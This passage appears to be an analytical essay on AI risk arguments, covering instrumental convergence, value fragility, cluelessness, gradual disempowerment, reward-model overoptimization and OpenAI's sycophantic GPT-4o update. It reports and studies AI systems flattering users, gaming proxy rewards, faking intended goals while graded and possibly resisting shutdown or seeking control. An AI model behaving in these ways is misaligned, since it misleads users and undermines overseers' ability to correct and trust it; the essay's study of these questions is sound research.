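An agent has to choose between two doors. Behind the large door it can still pick any of nine outcomes, and behind the small door there is only one. If the values of the ten outcomes are drawn independently at random from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind the large door nine times in ten.

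The values don't have to be independent. Suppose the ten outcomes have ten different values, and we repeatedly shift every value along by one place, with the last moving to the first. This gives ten arrangements, each a different goal, and the top value falls on each outcome exactly once. So nine of these ten goals favour the large door, whatever the values are.

Turner and his colleagues extended this kind of argument to problems with many steps, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. Roughly, if the options available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then the first choice is at least as good under at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. In Pac-Man, one of their examples, the game ends if a ghost eats the player, while a surviving player can still reach many different states. For most reward functions,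 an optimal player who cares enough about the distant future therefore avoids the ghosts.

How much this tells us about AI depends on whether the larger door is free. Suppose that all the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that going through the large door costs c. The share of goals that still favour it is

0.9 − c + c¹⁰/10

A penalty of 0.5, half the difference in value between the worst and best possible outcomes, reduces the share from 90% to 40%. If the agent has to wait for the nine outcomes and the delay halves their value to it, the share falls to 45%. Half the time, an agent satisfied with any outcome worth at least 0.5 doesn't need the large door, because the single outcome behind the small door is good enough.

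Modest or short-range goals may give an agent little reason to seek power. Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes this point with a timed game of chess. A person who cares most about winning the current game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to become a better player.

A more serious problem is that training doesn't draw goals at random. Developers can train a system to stop when someone tells it to. In the example, "stopped when told" might be the single outcome behind the small door, and the training would aim to make the system rank that outcome highest of the ten. If the training works four times out of five, at most one system in five will prefer the large door, even though that door is better under nine-tenths of the possible goals. To predict a trained system's goals, we need to know which goals training tends to produce, and we can't learn that from the theorem.

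This objection is strong against the theorem but weaker against the original idea. Omohundro didn't need a random draw to argue that money and computing power are useful. One can check directly whether extra resources would help with a goal that a developer might actually choose. They would obviously help increase a company's revenue, and they would also help with a lot of other work that people would pay an AI to do.

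### What the critics leave standing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He finds that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires as they are, and making choices that allow it more choices later. The bias against chance appears when an agent can have X for certain, Y for certain, or a coin toss between them, because the toss is never worth more to the agent than the better of the two.

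Gallow finds no such bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that his results support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Even a real bias can be a poor basis for a forecast. If an agent has a thousand plans and a bias makes one of them twice as likely, the agent will still almost certainly choose a different one.

In a 2025 paper on whether artificial agents will pursue power by default, Christian Tarsney is a little more favourable. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it may not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing what the agent wants. If one door leads to outcomes 1 to 5 and another to outcomes 6 to 10, neither gives more power in general. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute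 power.

The doors show why. If one door leads to all ten outcomes and the other to only five of them, the larger door is at least as good for every possible goal, so the result doesn't depend on drawing goals at random. But this assumes that an attempt to open the larger door can't fail. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, failure is worth 0, and the outcomes' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of goals that favour the attempt is p⁵/2. This is about 30% if the attempt succeeds nine times in ten, and less than 2% if it succeeds half the time. An AI that would certainly lose a fight for control has little reason to start one, but it might have a good reason if it gained more capability and access.

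In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended his 2021 theorem beyond optimal agents to decision-makers that a change of parameters can redirect toward many different targets. But Turner has since warned against treating the 2021 theorem as evidence about trained networks, because it concerns policies that are optimal for a reward function, and a network trained with rewards needn't be optimal or have reward as its goal.

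Instrumental convergence therefore supports a narrower forecast than readers of Omohundro and Bostrom often take from it. If an AI has ambitious goals for the distant future, and a good chance of gaining a great deal of control while giving up little, it will probably try to gain that control. That would be enough to predict what kind of effects it will have. But each condition is a claim about a particular system, and none follows merely from the system having a goal.

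### From directed to bad

Premise 5 is that a substantial share of the targets AI systems might have would be bad for people. This doesn't follow even if AI systems would gather resources whatever their goals, since hospitals and charities gather resources too.

The usual argument for the premise is that people value many different things, and most narrow targets leave out nearly all of them. Leaving things out becomes harmful when pursuing the target uses up something people need. A chess engine's goal omits everything people care about except chess, without hurting anyone. Grace, in her AI Impacts essay, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they are in conflict. Premise 5 therefore also depends on instrumental convergence, and the conditions on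 that forecast apply here too.

Yudkowsky also claims that value is "fragile", so even a goal close to ours would produce a worthless future. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one otherwise perfect moment.

Grace replies that this shows only what happens when somebody removes a component of value entirely. A system that learns from a lot of data is more likely to get the components slightly wrong. She compares values to faces, which look terrible without a nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave the nose out. People make that kind of mistake when they work from memory, as when a child draws a face without a nose or someone tries to write down human values and leaves out boredom.

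A small calculation supports her distinction. Suppose that people value ten things equally, that an AI divides 100 units of resources among them, and that the value of the result is the geometric mean of the ten amounts. The best division gives 10 units to each, for a value of 10. If the AI gives one of the ten no weight at all, that one gets nothing and the value of the whole is 0. But if the AI gives it half the proper weight, it gets 5 units, the others get about 10.6 each, and the value is about 9.8. Halving a component costs 2%, and deleting it costs everything. (With a sum in place of the geometric mean, even deleting it would cost nothing, because the AI would spend the same 100 units on the other nine.)

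Grace also questions how close an AI's values need to be to human values. People's values differ, probably even after long reflection. If an AI's values fell within the human range, a future under its control needn't be worse, in expectation, than one under someone else's control. Premise 5 requires this comparison with a baseline. A wider range includes values that aren't especially good but that laws and incentives can keep in check, as they do with most selfish people. Grace thinks this range is probably narrower for more capable agents.

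Grace notes an important exception to her argument. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals to gain the freedom to pursue others. Its real goals could be almost anything, and the face comparison wouldn't be reassuring, because the system would perform perfectly for as long as anyone was grading it. If training rarely produces such systems, Grace thinks the remaining gap between AI and human values may well be very small. So the disagreement about premise 5 is largely about how often training produces them, and we can't determine that by counting the possible goals.

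How good an AI's goals have to be also depends on what people hand over to it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith criticises one of the central arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He aims to control the motivations and options of AI systems well enough that people can safely use their labour. This standard is much lower than being fit to run the world unsupervised. A system with quite alien tastes could meet it, as long as those tastes didn't lead it to seek more control than people had given it.

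## Large consequences that nobody aims at

The reply to the butterfly objection uses goals to explain why AI's large consequences might be dangerous when a butterfly's are not. But large effects can be harmful on average even when nobody aims at them. This is true of asteroid impacts and may be true of AI. A butterfly's large effects are roughly harmless on average because the good and bad ones cancel out.

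### Do unforeseen effects cancel?

If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay her, yourself and many other people by a few seconds. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016), these delays change who is later born, just as lifting a finger did in Naiff and Goel's example. The effects of your stopping then include the whole lives of those people and their descendants.

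Some earlier philosophers hoped that such effects would fade like ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this, because the number of people whose identities you affect probably grows with each generation. She also rejects the hope that the effects will in fact cancel. Suppose that each of n unforeseen effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good. The total is then a random walk, and its average distance from zero is about

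√(2n/π)

which grows with n. For 10,000 effects it is about 80 units. If helping the old lady does one unit of foreseeable good, stopping turns out better than walking on only about 50.4% of the time.

The *expected* value of stopping is still exactly one unit, because the unforeseen gains and losses average out to zero. Greaves argues that for any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. So you know which choice is better in expectation, even though you have almost no idea which will turn out better.

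Greaves was answering James Lenman, who argued in 2000 that ignorance of this kind defeats consequentialism, the view that the consequences of an act determine whether it is right. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) gives one version of his argument. The Holocaust changed who was later born, so if consequentialism is true, it is nearly impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. But he obviously did, so on this argument consequentialism is false.

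One of Lenman's objections to the appeal to expected value is that it needs a principle of indifference, under which we give equal probability to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. This principle can give contradictory probabilities. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, the principle seems to make the chance of a red cover both one half (red or not red) and one in ten (if there are ten possible colours).

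Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, accepts that nobody can defend the principle of indifference independently but thinks practical reasoning would collapse without it. Greaves thinks some restricted version must be true, even if nobody knows how to state that version, because the statistics behind medical trials already rely on something similar. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, replies with a statistical argument that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though we don't know most of the distant effects.

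Reasoning about a butterfly's flap relies less on the principle than reasoning about a moral choice does. We derived the bound on how much a tiny nudge can change a forecast by assuming that the forecaster spreads probability evenly over a range of starting states. But any smooth spread that is wide compared with the nudge gives nearly the same result, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide whether "storm" and "no storm" are equally likely.

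Lenman also called it "a sophistry" to treat an expected value of zero based on total ignorance like one based on knowing that an act will have no significant consequences. A reply with the same title as his paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, imagines a box from the gods that, if opened, will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. You should care enormously which it will do, and wish you knew, but you have no reason to open the box or to leave it shut.

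Opening the box is harmless on average, and it also adds no risk. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the chance of a holocaust is one half whether you open the box or not. A very cautious person might accept a worse average to avoid a gamble, but leaving the box shut doesn't avoid this one. Likewise, the future is equally risky whether or not a butterfly flaps its wings.

Even knowing the consequences wouldn't necessarily help you choose. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, imagines that God tells you what would happen if you arrived at the pub at one millisecond rather than the next. One arrival time leads to a future full of Buddhas and Einsteins, the other to Hitlers and Stalins. You still couldn't use the information, because nobody can time their arrival to the millisecond, a problem Hájek calls "clumsiness".

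### Butterflies and bednets

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's *simple cluelessness*. In *complex cluelessness*, we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would systematically tend to be better than those of the alternative, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

One of her examples is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. The usual estimates of its value count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, and it is unclear whether that is good or bad. Foreign money for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it themselves. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these considerations aren't symmetrical, so nothing guarantees that they cancel.

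A butterfly presents simple cluelessness because its distant consequences are chaotic. A new technology usually presents complex cluelessness because many of its consequences are systematic, but we don't know whether they are good or bad overall. AI might speed up medical research, but it might also make most workers unnecessary and leave them with little bargaining power. It is not equally plausible that *not* developing AI would make workers unnecessary.

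Greaves tentatively suggests representing the beliefs of someone in this position with a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 10% without some technology, and reasonable ways of weighing the evidence give estimates from 5% to 20% with it. The technology might then halve the risk or double it, so we can't say that it makes no difference to the risk in expectation.

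This doesn't mean that people should be paralysed. Greaves points out that people face the same problem when they choose a career or decide whether to have children, and most of them manage. She also allows that a rational person may have to settle on a number. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. That would matter a good deal for ethics, but it matters less here, because whether an act changes the probability of a storm is a different question from whether we know how to act well.

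### Asteroids and switches

The asteroid that hit what is now Mexico about 66 million years ago wiped out most species, including all the dinosaurs except birds. It had no goal, but its effects were systematic. An astronomer who had seen it coming could have predicted a mass extinction without knowing which forest would burn first or what the weather would be that day. An impact that size pushes conditions across the planet far beyond what most large animals can survive.

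Lenman compares the unforeseeable consequences of our acts with those of earthquakes and meteor impacts, which may matter enormously without being matters of *moral* concern. For an argument about risk, the comparison leaves out an important difference. Unlike a butterfly flapping its wings, a large approaching meteor gives people who know about it a reason to expect disaster.

Unaimed change can also do systematic harm without a large blow, if the thing it changes is highly ordered. Suppose that a machine has 20 switches and works better the more of them are set correctly. If all 20 are right, flipping any one makes the machine worse. If only 10 are right, a random flip is as likely to help as to hurt. When r switches are right, the expected change in that number from one random flip is

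1 − r/10

which is −1 when all 20 are right, −0.5 when 15 are right and 0 when 10 are right.

If all the switches start out right, the expected number still right after k random flips is

10 + 10 × 0.9ᵏ

or about 13.5 after ten flips and 11.2 after twenty. An observer can predict this decline without knowing which switches will flip. There is only one way for all 20 to be right, but there are 184,756 ways for exactly half of them to be.

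A civilisation is a fairly ordered system, so a random disturbance that adds flips will usually make it worse. Wind, delays and accidents flip its switches all the time, and one butterfly's wingbeat affects which switches flip without noticeably affecting how many. A new technology can change the number of flips. If it doubles the number of random flips from ten to twenty, the expected number of correct switches falls by more than two, even though nobody wanted to break anything.

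There are two reasons not to conclude that every new technology is harmful. The world still has a lot of disease and poverty, so many of its switches are wrong, and people don't adopt inventions blindly. Suppose that only ten of the 20 switches are right, and that a repairer checks the machine after every random flip and reverses the flips that make it worse. On average, all 20 switches will be right after about 59 random flips. But this works only if the repairer notices the damage and can undo it, and people can't, by definition, recover from an existential catastrophe.

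### Drift without a planner

People who drive to work help warm the planet without intending to. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses greenhouse gases as a model for how AI could cause an existential catastrophe without a superintelligence intending one. Each emission is minor, but their effects accumulate in the same direction.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* risks from *accumulative* ones. In a decisive catastrophe, something like a misaligned superintelligence causes abrupt disaster. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, machines have eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments have normalised mass surveillance. A cyberattack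 then disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Nobody in the story aims at the collapse of civilisation, though somebody presumably launches the cyberattack deliberately. The particular trigger is also fairly unimportant. Suppose that a healthy society has a one in a thousand chance each year of suffering a shock it can't survive, and a weakened one has a one in fifty chance. Over 50 years, the probability of collapse is about 5% for the healthy society and about 64% for the weakened one. Nobody can predict which shock will cause the collapse or when, but the loss of resilience is a systematic consequence.

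Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruptions spread, but weaker evidence that they can become irreversible, since the supply chains and economies it disrupted largely recovered.

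*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how economies, cultures and states could drift away from serving people without a sudden collapse. It argues that these systems serve people reasonably well partly because they can't function without human participation. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems replace people in these roles, companies and governments will have much less reason to look after them. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and therefore depend less on their citizens.

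In their account, a drift away from human interests can occur even if no AI system plots against anyone and every system follows its own instructions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent.

Such a drift can happen without a planner because many separate decisions are biased in the same direction. If each step in the earlier 10,000-step random walk is 52% likely to go up instead of 50%, the total will be about 400, give or take 100 or so. Similarly, if most managers have a slight reason to replace a person with a machine, their decisions can add up to a large change without anyone coordinating them.

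Whether the lean will last is more doubtful. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it. He says they depict a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed their course. He thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could by itself cause a major social upheaval before such AI arrives, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run on it.

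This is partly unfair to Kulveit and his co-authors, who do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that pressures in one part of society spill over into others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising. Remedies can also create new dependence. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, it gains economic power over them just as they lose theirs over it. These are reasons resistance might fail, but Jedlička is right that they don't settle how often it would. His upheaval might also be harmful, and nobody would have aimed at it.

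None of these cases depends on the premises about goals. Successful optimization is enough to produce a systematic consequence, since steering toward a kind of outcome makes it more likely, unless it was bound to happen anyway. But consequences can also be systematic without optimization. A simpler reply to the butterfly objection is that AI, unlike a wingbeat, will probably make some important kinds of outcome more or less likely. This reply doesn't assume that any AI system has a goal.

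The simpler reply proves less, however, because it also applies to electricity. A critic can still ask why AI's systematic effects should be bad. An answer has to identify a particular mechanism, such as workers losing bargaining power, and defend it against opposing considerations. This brings back complex cluelessness, which the general observation that AI is a big deal does not resolve.

### What happens when something is in the way

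Unaimed effects can be catastrophic, but goals still matter a great deal to anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe. If the owner of a house locks nine of its ten doors, a sleepwalker who tries one door at random gets out one time in ten, while a burglar who tries every door always gets in.

An asteroid, like the sleepwalker, does nothing to get back on course after being pushed off it. If an asteroid is ten years from hitting the Earth, changing its speed by two centimetres per second shifts its position by about 6,300 kilometres over that time, ignoring the details of orbits. That is roughly the Earth's radius, and may be enough to make the asteroid miss. A robot trying to reach the Earth would correct its path after the same push.

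Optimization also reduces the force needed for a large systematic effect. The asteroid changed the world predictably because it carried enormous energy, whereas the operator who eliminated storms in the chaotic map needed only good measurements and tiny nudges.

Global warming is a less clear-cut case than an asteroid. If one country burns less oil, the oil market may lead others to burn more, because lower demand brings down the price. Nothing in the physics of the atmosphere has this effect. A market can work around an obstacle even though nobody intends the overall result. When frost destroys the coffee crop in one country, higher prices lead farmers elsewhere to plant more, so shops still have coffee.

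Natural selection does something similar without anyone intending it. An antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in a population, but any resistant ones survive and multiply, and eventually the drug may stop working. Kulveit and colleagues note that selection favours reproductive success, which often promotes an animal's welfare but is distinct from it.

Responding to obstacles is a sign of optimization, but it doesn't require intention. By Alex Flint's definition, both a coffee market and an evolving population of bacteria can be optimizing systems, since they return to a small set of states after many kinds of disturbance. So there are two quite different kinds of danger that nobody aims at, because some unplanned processes adapt when people try to stop them and others don't.

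Gradual disempowerment would probably be one of those processes, at least in part. Kulveit and his co-authors expect that people who resist the pressure to hand work over to AI will eventually lose out to those who don't. If one company insists on having a person check every decision, its customers may move to a faster competitor. A rule requiring these checks of every competitor would work better, because it removes the advantage of skipping them. But a market contains people who plan, and some of them may try to repeal the rule or move their business abroad.

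How far ahead a process can respond therefore matters, as well as whether it responds. Selection can act only on variants that already exist, and it can't preserve a variant that is harmful now just because it will be useful later. If the obstacle is severe enough, the species dies out. A planner, by contrast, can act before the obstacle is in place. For example, a company that expects a regulation can lobby against it, and an AI that expected people to switch it off might try to stop them.

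## Optimization pressure in training and its effect on AI behaviour

Natural selection very strongly optimized both the cheetah and the oyster's shell, but only the cheetah pursues goals, such as catching food. Training an AI model is also a kind of selection, so we can't infer from the power of training whether the finished model is more like the cheetah or the shell. Premise 4, that AI systems are goal-directed to a sufficient degree, requires them to be more like the cheetah. But even a model that is more like the shell could have large systematic effects.

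### Selection and control

Abram Demski argues in the 2019 essay *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimization" for two different things. *Selection* means trying many options, getting feedback on each and keeping a good one. A failed attempt wastes only time. *Control* allows only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile can adjust its course in flight, but it can't start again after hitting a hill.

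A language model is a program that produces text using millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training is selection because it repeatedly changes those numbers and keeps the changes that improve the model's results. After the model's release, each conversation happens only once, so any steering the model does there is control.

Strong selection doesn't always produce a controller, as the bottle cap shows. Some controllers search through options, as a chess program does with possible moves, but others, such as thermostats, don't. Demski notes that good controllers very often come from selection, as when engineers train a neural network in a simulator to control a robot. Heavy training is therefore a good reason to check whether a model steers, but it doesn't prove that the model does.

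Selection is easier to measure than control because we can compare the selected option with a random draw from all the options. A controller takes only one path, so we have to guess what would have happened otherwise. Demski concedes that the boundary is blurry. For example, natural selection would not fit a definition of selection as a process in which only the final result matters, because every generation has to survive.

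### A lean without a plan

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model on examples of ideal replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it gives the model prompts, rates the replies using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely.

Suppose that half of a model's replies flatter the user. The developers take replies in pairs and ask people which one they prefer. When only one of the two is flattering, people choose it 60% of the time. The developers then train the model to write replies like the preferred ones, and repeat the process. If p is the share of flattering replies, each round changes it to

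p' = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

The share goes from 50% to 55% after one round, about 89% after ten and nearly 99% after twenty. A mild preference among the raters has led the model to flatter people almost constantly. The model didn't plan this, and it needn't contain any representation of the raters or what they like.

Training can also produce habits that nobody would think to ask for. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories by having other models judge the stories in pairs. In one setting, the highest-rated version of the trained writing model opened 94% of its stories with the same line.

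### How hard training presses

The simplest way to apply pressure is *best-of-n*, in which the model writes n replies and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. We can measure the pressure by how far the distribution of picked replies differs from that of the model's ordinary replies. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Garrabrant's proposal also uses, but with the two distributions in the opposite order.

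Let u be the share of the model's ordinary replies that score no higher than a given reply. For a single reply, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n replies, its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is

∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. (Yudkowsky's measure gives a higher figure, partly because it also gives credit for luck.)

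*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has two possible replies and gives each half the time, picking the best of ten yields the better reply 99.9% of the time. Raising n further gains almost nothing, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or one bit, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same reply twice, as is usual with long texts.

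### When the proxy stops working

The scoring program is a proxy for what people want. It is often a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The mildest form of this comes from random error. Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 replies will have a score about 4.6 above average, but its quality will be only about 2.3 above average, because half the apparent advantage is error. Picking directly by quality would have gained 3.2, but harder selection by score still gives better replies.

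Optimization pressure does more harm when it pushes replies outside the range in which the score was reliable. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length. Strong enough selection will then produce answers so long that they are worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the people. They used its judgments to train smaller reward models as proxies, selected replies using a proxy, and checked the results against the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

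R = d(α − βd)

where R is the improvement in the gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. The improvement is greatest at d = α/2β and gone at twice that distance. Since the divergence is d², applying four times the ideal number of nats undoes the whole benefit. Gao and his co-authors chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

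Reinforcement learning produced a differently shaped curve and required far more divergence than best-of-n to get similar results. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using divergence to compare methods. A model can change a lot without affecting its score, and a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect.

They also note that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are. Because a gold model stood in for people, the experiments couldn't detect cases where people's judgments differ from what they really want.

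### What has changed since 2022

Overoptimization also occurs in newer training methods that adjust a model directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The comparisons are themselves a proxy, and a model can fit them too closely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

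It helps to gather new comparisons as the model changes, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the benefit shrinks with each round.

We now know more about how much pressure a proxy can take. Gao and his co-authors had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model, in which the greatest achievable improvement grows roughly as

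√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence in nats. Pressure beyond about ln M nats brings no further benefit and may do harm. Doubling the useful pressure therefore means squaring the amount of data, for example from a thousand comparisons to a million.

The part of the rule about data was tested with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The rule fitted the peak scores closely. With the smallest proxies, a logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Nobody has yet tested the rule with human judges.

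Raychev and his co-authors found that a more accurate proxy can be worse to train with. Some of the judges they compared wrote out their reasoning before choosing a story, and others gave only an answer. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, writers trained by the answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the same gold model. One writer trained by a reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and had fallen to 501 by the end of training.

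This may be because the writer's stories become less like the ones in the test as training goes on, but the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so we can't tell from the experiment whether reasoning was the cause. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare the best stories, it preferred those from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The most useful lesson is probably that developers can't use a proxy's accuracy on a fixed test to predict how well it will hold up under optimization pressure.

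In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a much more capable AI that optimizes a proxy that scores outcomes. In their model, random behaviour is safe. A robot that moves at random falls over and stays down, but a superintelligent robot maximizing a randomly chosen score would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest, probably with terrible results for people. They prove that, under certain conditions, fully optimizing a fixed proxy leads to catastrophe unless the designers supply an enormous amount of information about what they want. They also show that even a poor proxy can be useful if the optimization pressure is light enough.

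How much information counts as enormous depends on how rare safe outcomes are. Marklund and his colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives in case its first choices prove impossible. But describing an entire future takes far more information than picking out a safe one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, identifying a safe one takes about ten bits. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about any other, though they also consider a limited form of generalization. A person who knows that one blackout is bad can guess that the next one will be too. So the theorem makes premise 5 more precise but doesn't establish it. Marklund and his colleagues also note that most known examples of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective are benign.

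### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

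OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

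Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update because of the good results from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call."

A second proxy is most useful when it fails in different circumstances from the first. The trial with users was a poor check because it had much the same weakness as the new reward signal. It measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model that has learned to please people will probably do well on all of these.

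OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement about the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A person might give a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan and regret it a year later.

OpenAI didn't want a flattering model, and its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the effect was systematic. Someone who knew about the new training signal could reasonably have guessed which way the model's behaviour would shift, even without being able to predict any particular reply.

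### Why many copies matter

If one human adviser has a slight bias, advisers with other biases may partly cancel it out, but copies of the same AI model all have the same bias.

Suppose that 1.2 billion people each make one choice a week between two options, and that each person is equally likely to choose either. If a chatbot influences every choice independently and at random, the number of people choosing the first option will typically differ from 600 million by about

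½ × √1,200,000,000 ≈ 17,000

in either direction. If the chatbot instead makes everyone one percentage point more likely to choose the first option, the number rises by 12 million. The one-point lean is an assumption for illustration, and nobody has measured a lean of that size across all of a chatbot's users.

The random variation grows with the square root of the number of people, while the effect of the lean grows in proportion to the number. For a one-point lean, the two are equal at 2,500 people. With 1.2 billion people, a lean that changes about one choice in 70,000 has an effect as large as the random variation. A small trial before release could not detect a lean that slight.

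Copying can turn an accident of training into a systematic effect. Suppose that the random numbers at the start of training determine which option the finished model will favour. Nobody can predict that option beforehand, but once the developer releases the model, anyone who tests one copy thoroughly can predict the direction of the total effect. This is possible because all the copies share the same tendency, whereas a million butterflies have no shared tendency to cause a tornado.

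The calculation exaggerates the likely effect in some ways, because people ignore a lot of advice and competing chatbots may lean in different directions. The effect also depends on what the model leans toward. A model that agrees with everyone will encourage one user to leave a job and another to stay, so it may hardly change how many people resign, though it could make both users too confident. The scale is realistic, though. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week and acknowledged that a single default personality couldn't suit all of them.

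### Is the lean adaptive?

A flattering model that reaches hundreds of millions of people is enough for the simpler reply to the butterfly objection, which needs AI to change the probability of some important kind of outcome. It isn't enough for premise 4, because a model with a consistent lean may do no more than an asteroid to get back on course. (How far the errors of current models are consistent rather than random is a separate question, which the next section examines.)

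OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions and then replaced the model, and did not report that the model did anything to get around either step. This is only weak evidence that the model had no goals of its own, because a chatbot answering questions had little opportunity to resist. AI agents that work on long tasks have more opportunities, so conclusions about them need separate evidence.

The training process was probably more adaptive than GPT-4o itself. If OpenAI had banned a few flattering phrases but kept giving the same weight to thumbs-up ratings, further training might well have produced other ways to flatter people. Users rate the model, their ratings shape the next version, and users then rate that version. This loop of company, users and training can steer toward approval even if no single model does. By Flint's definition, the loop is a better candidate for an optimizing system than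 GPT-4o was.

The loop was fairly slow, since OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. It also included people who could decide that approval was the wrong target. In April 2025 they decided this within days of releasing an update that had received good ratings in the trial.

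## Whether the errors of current AI models are systematic or random

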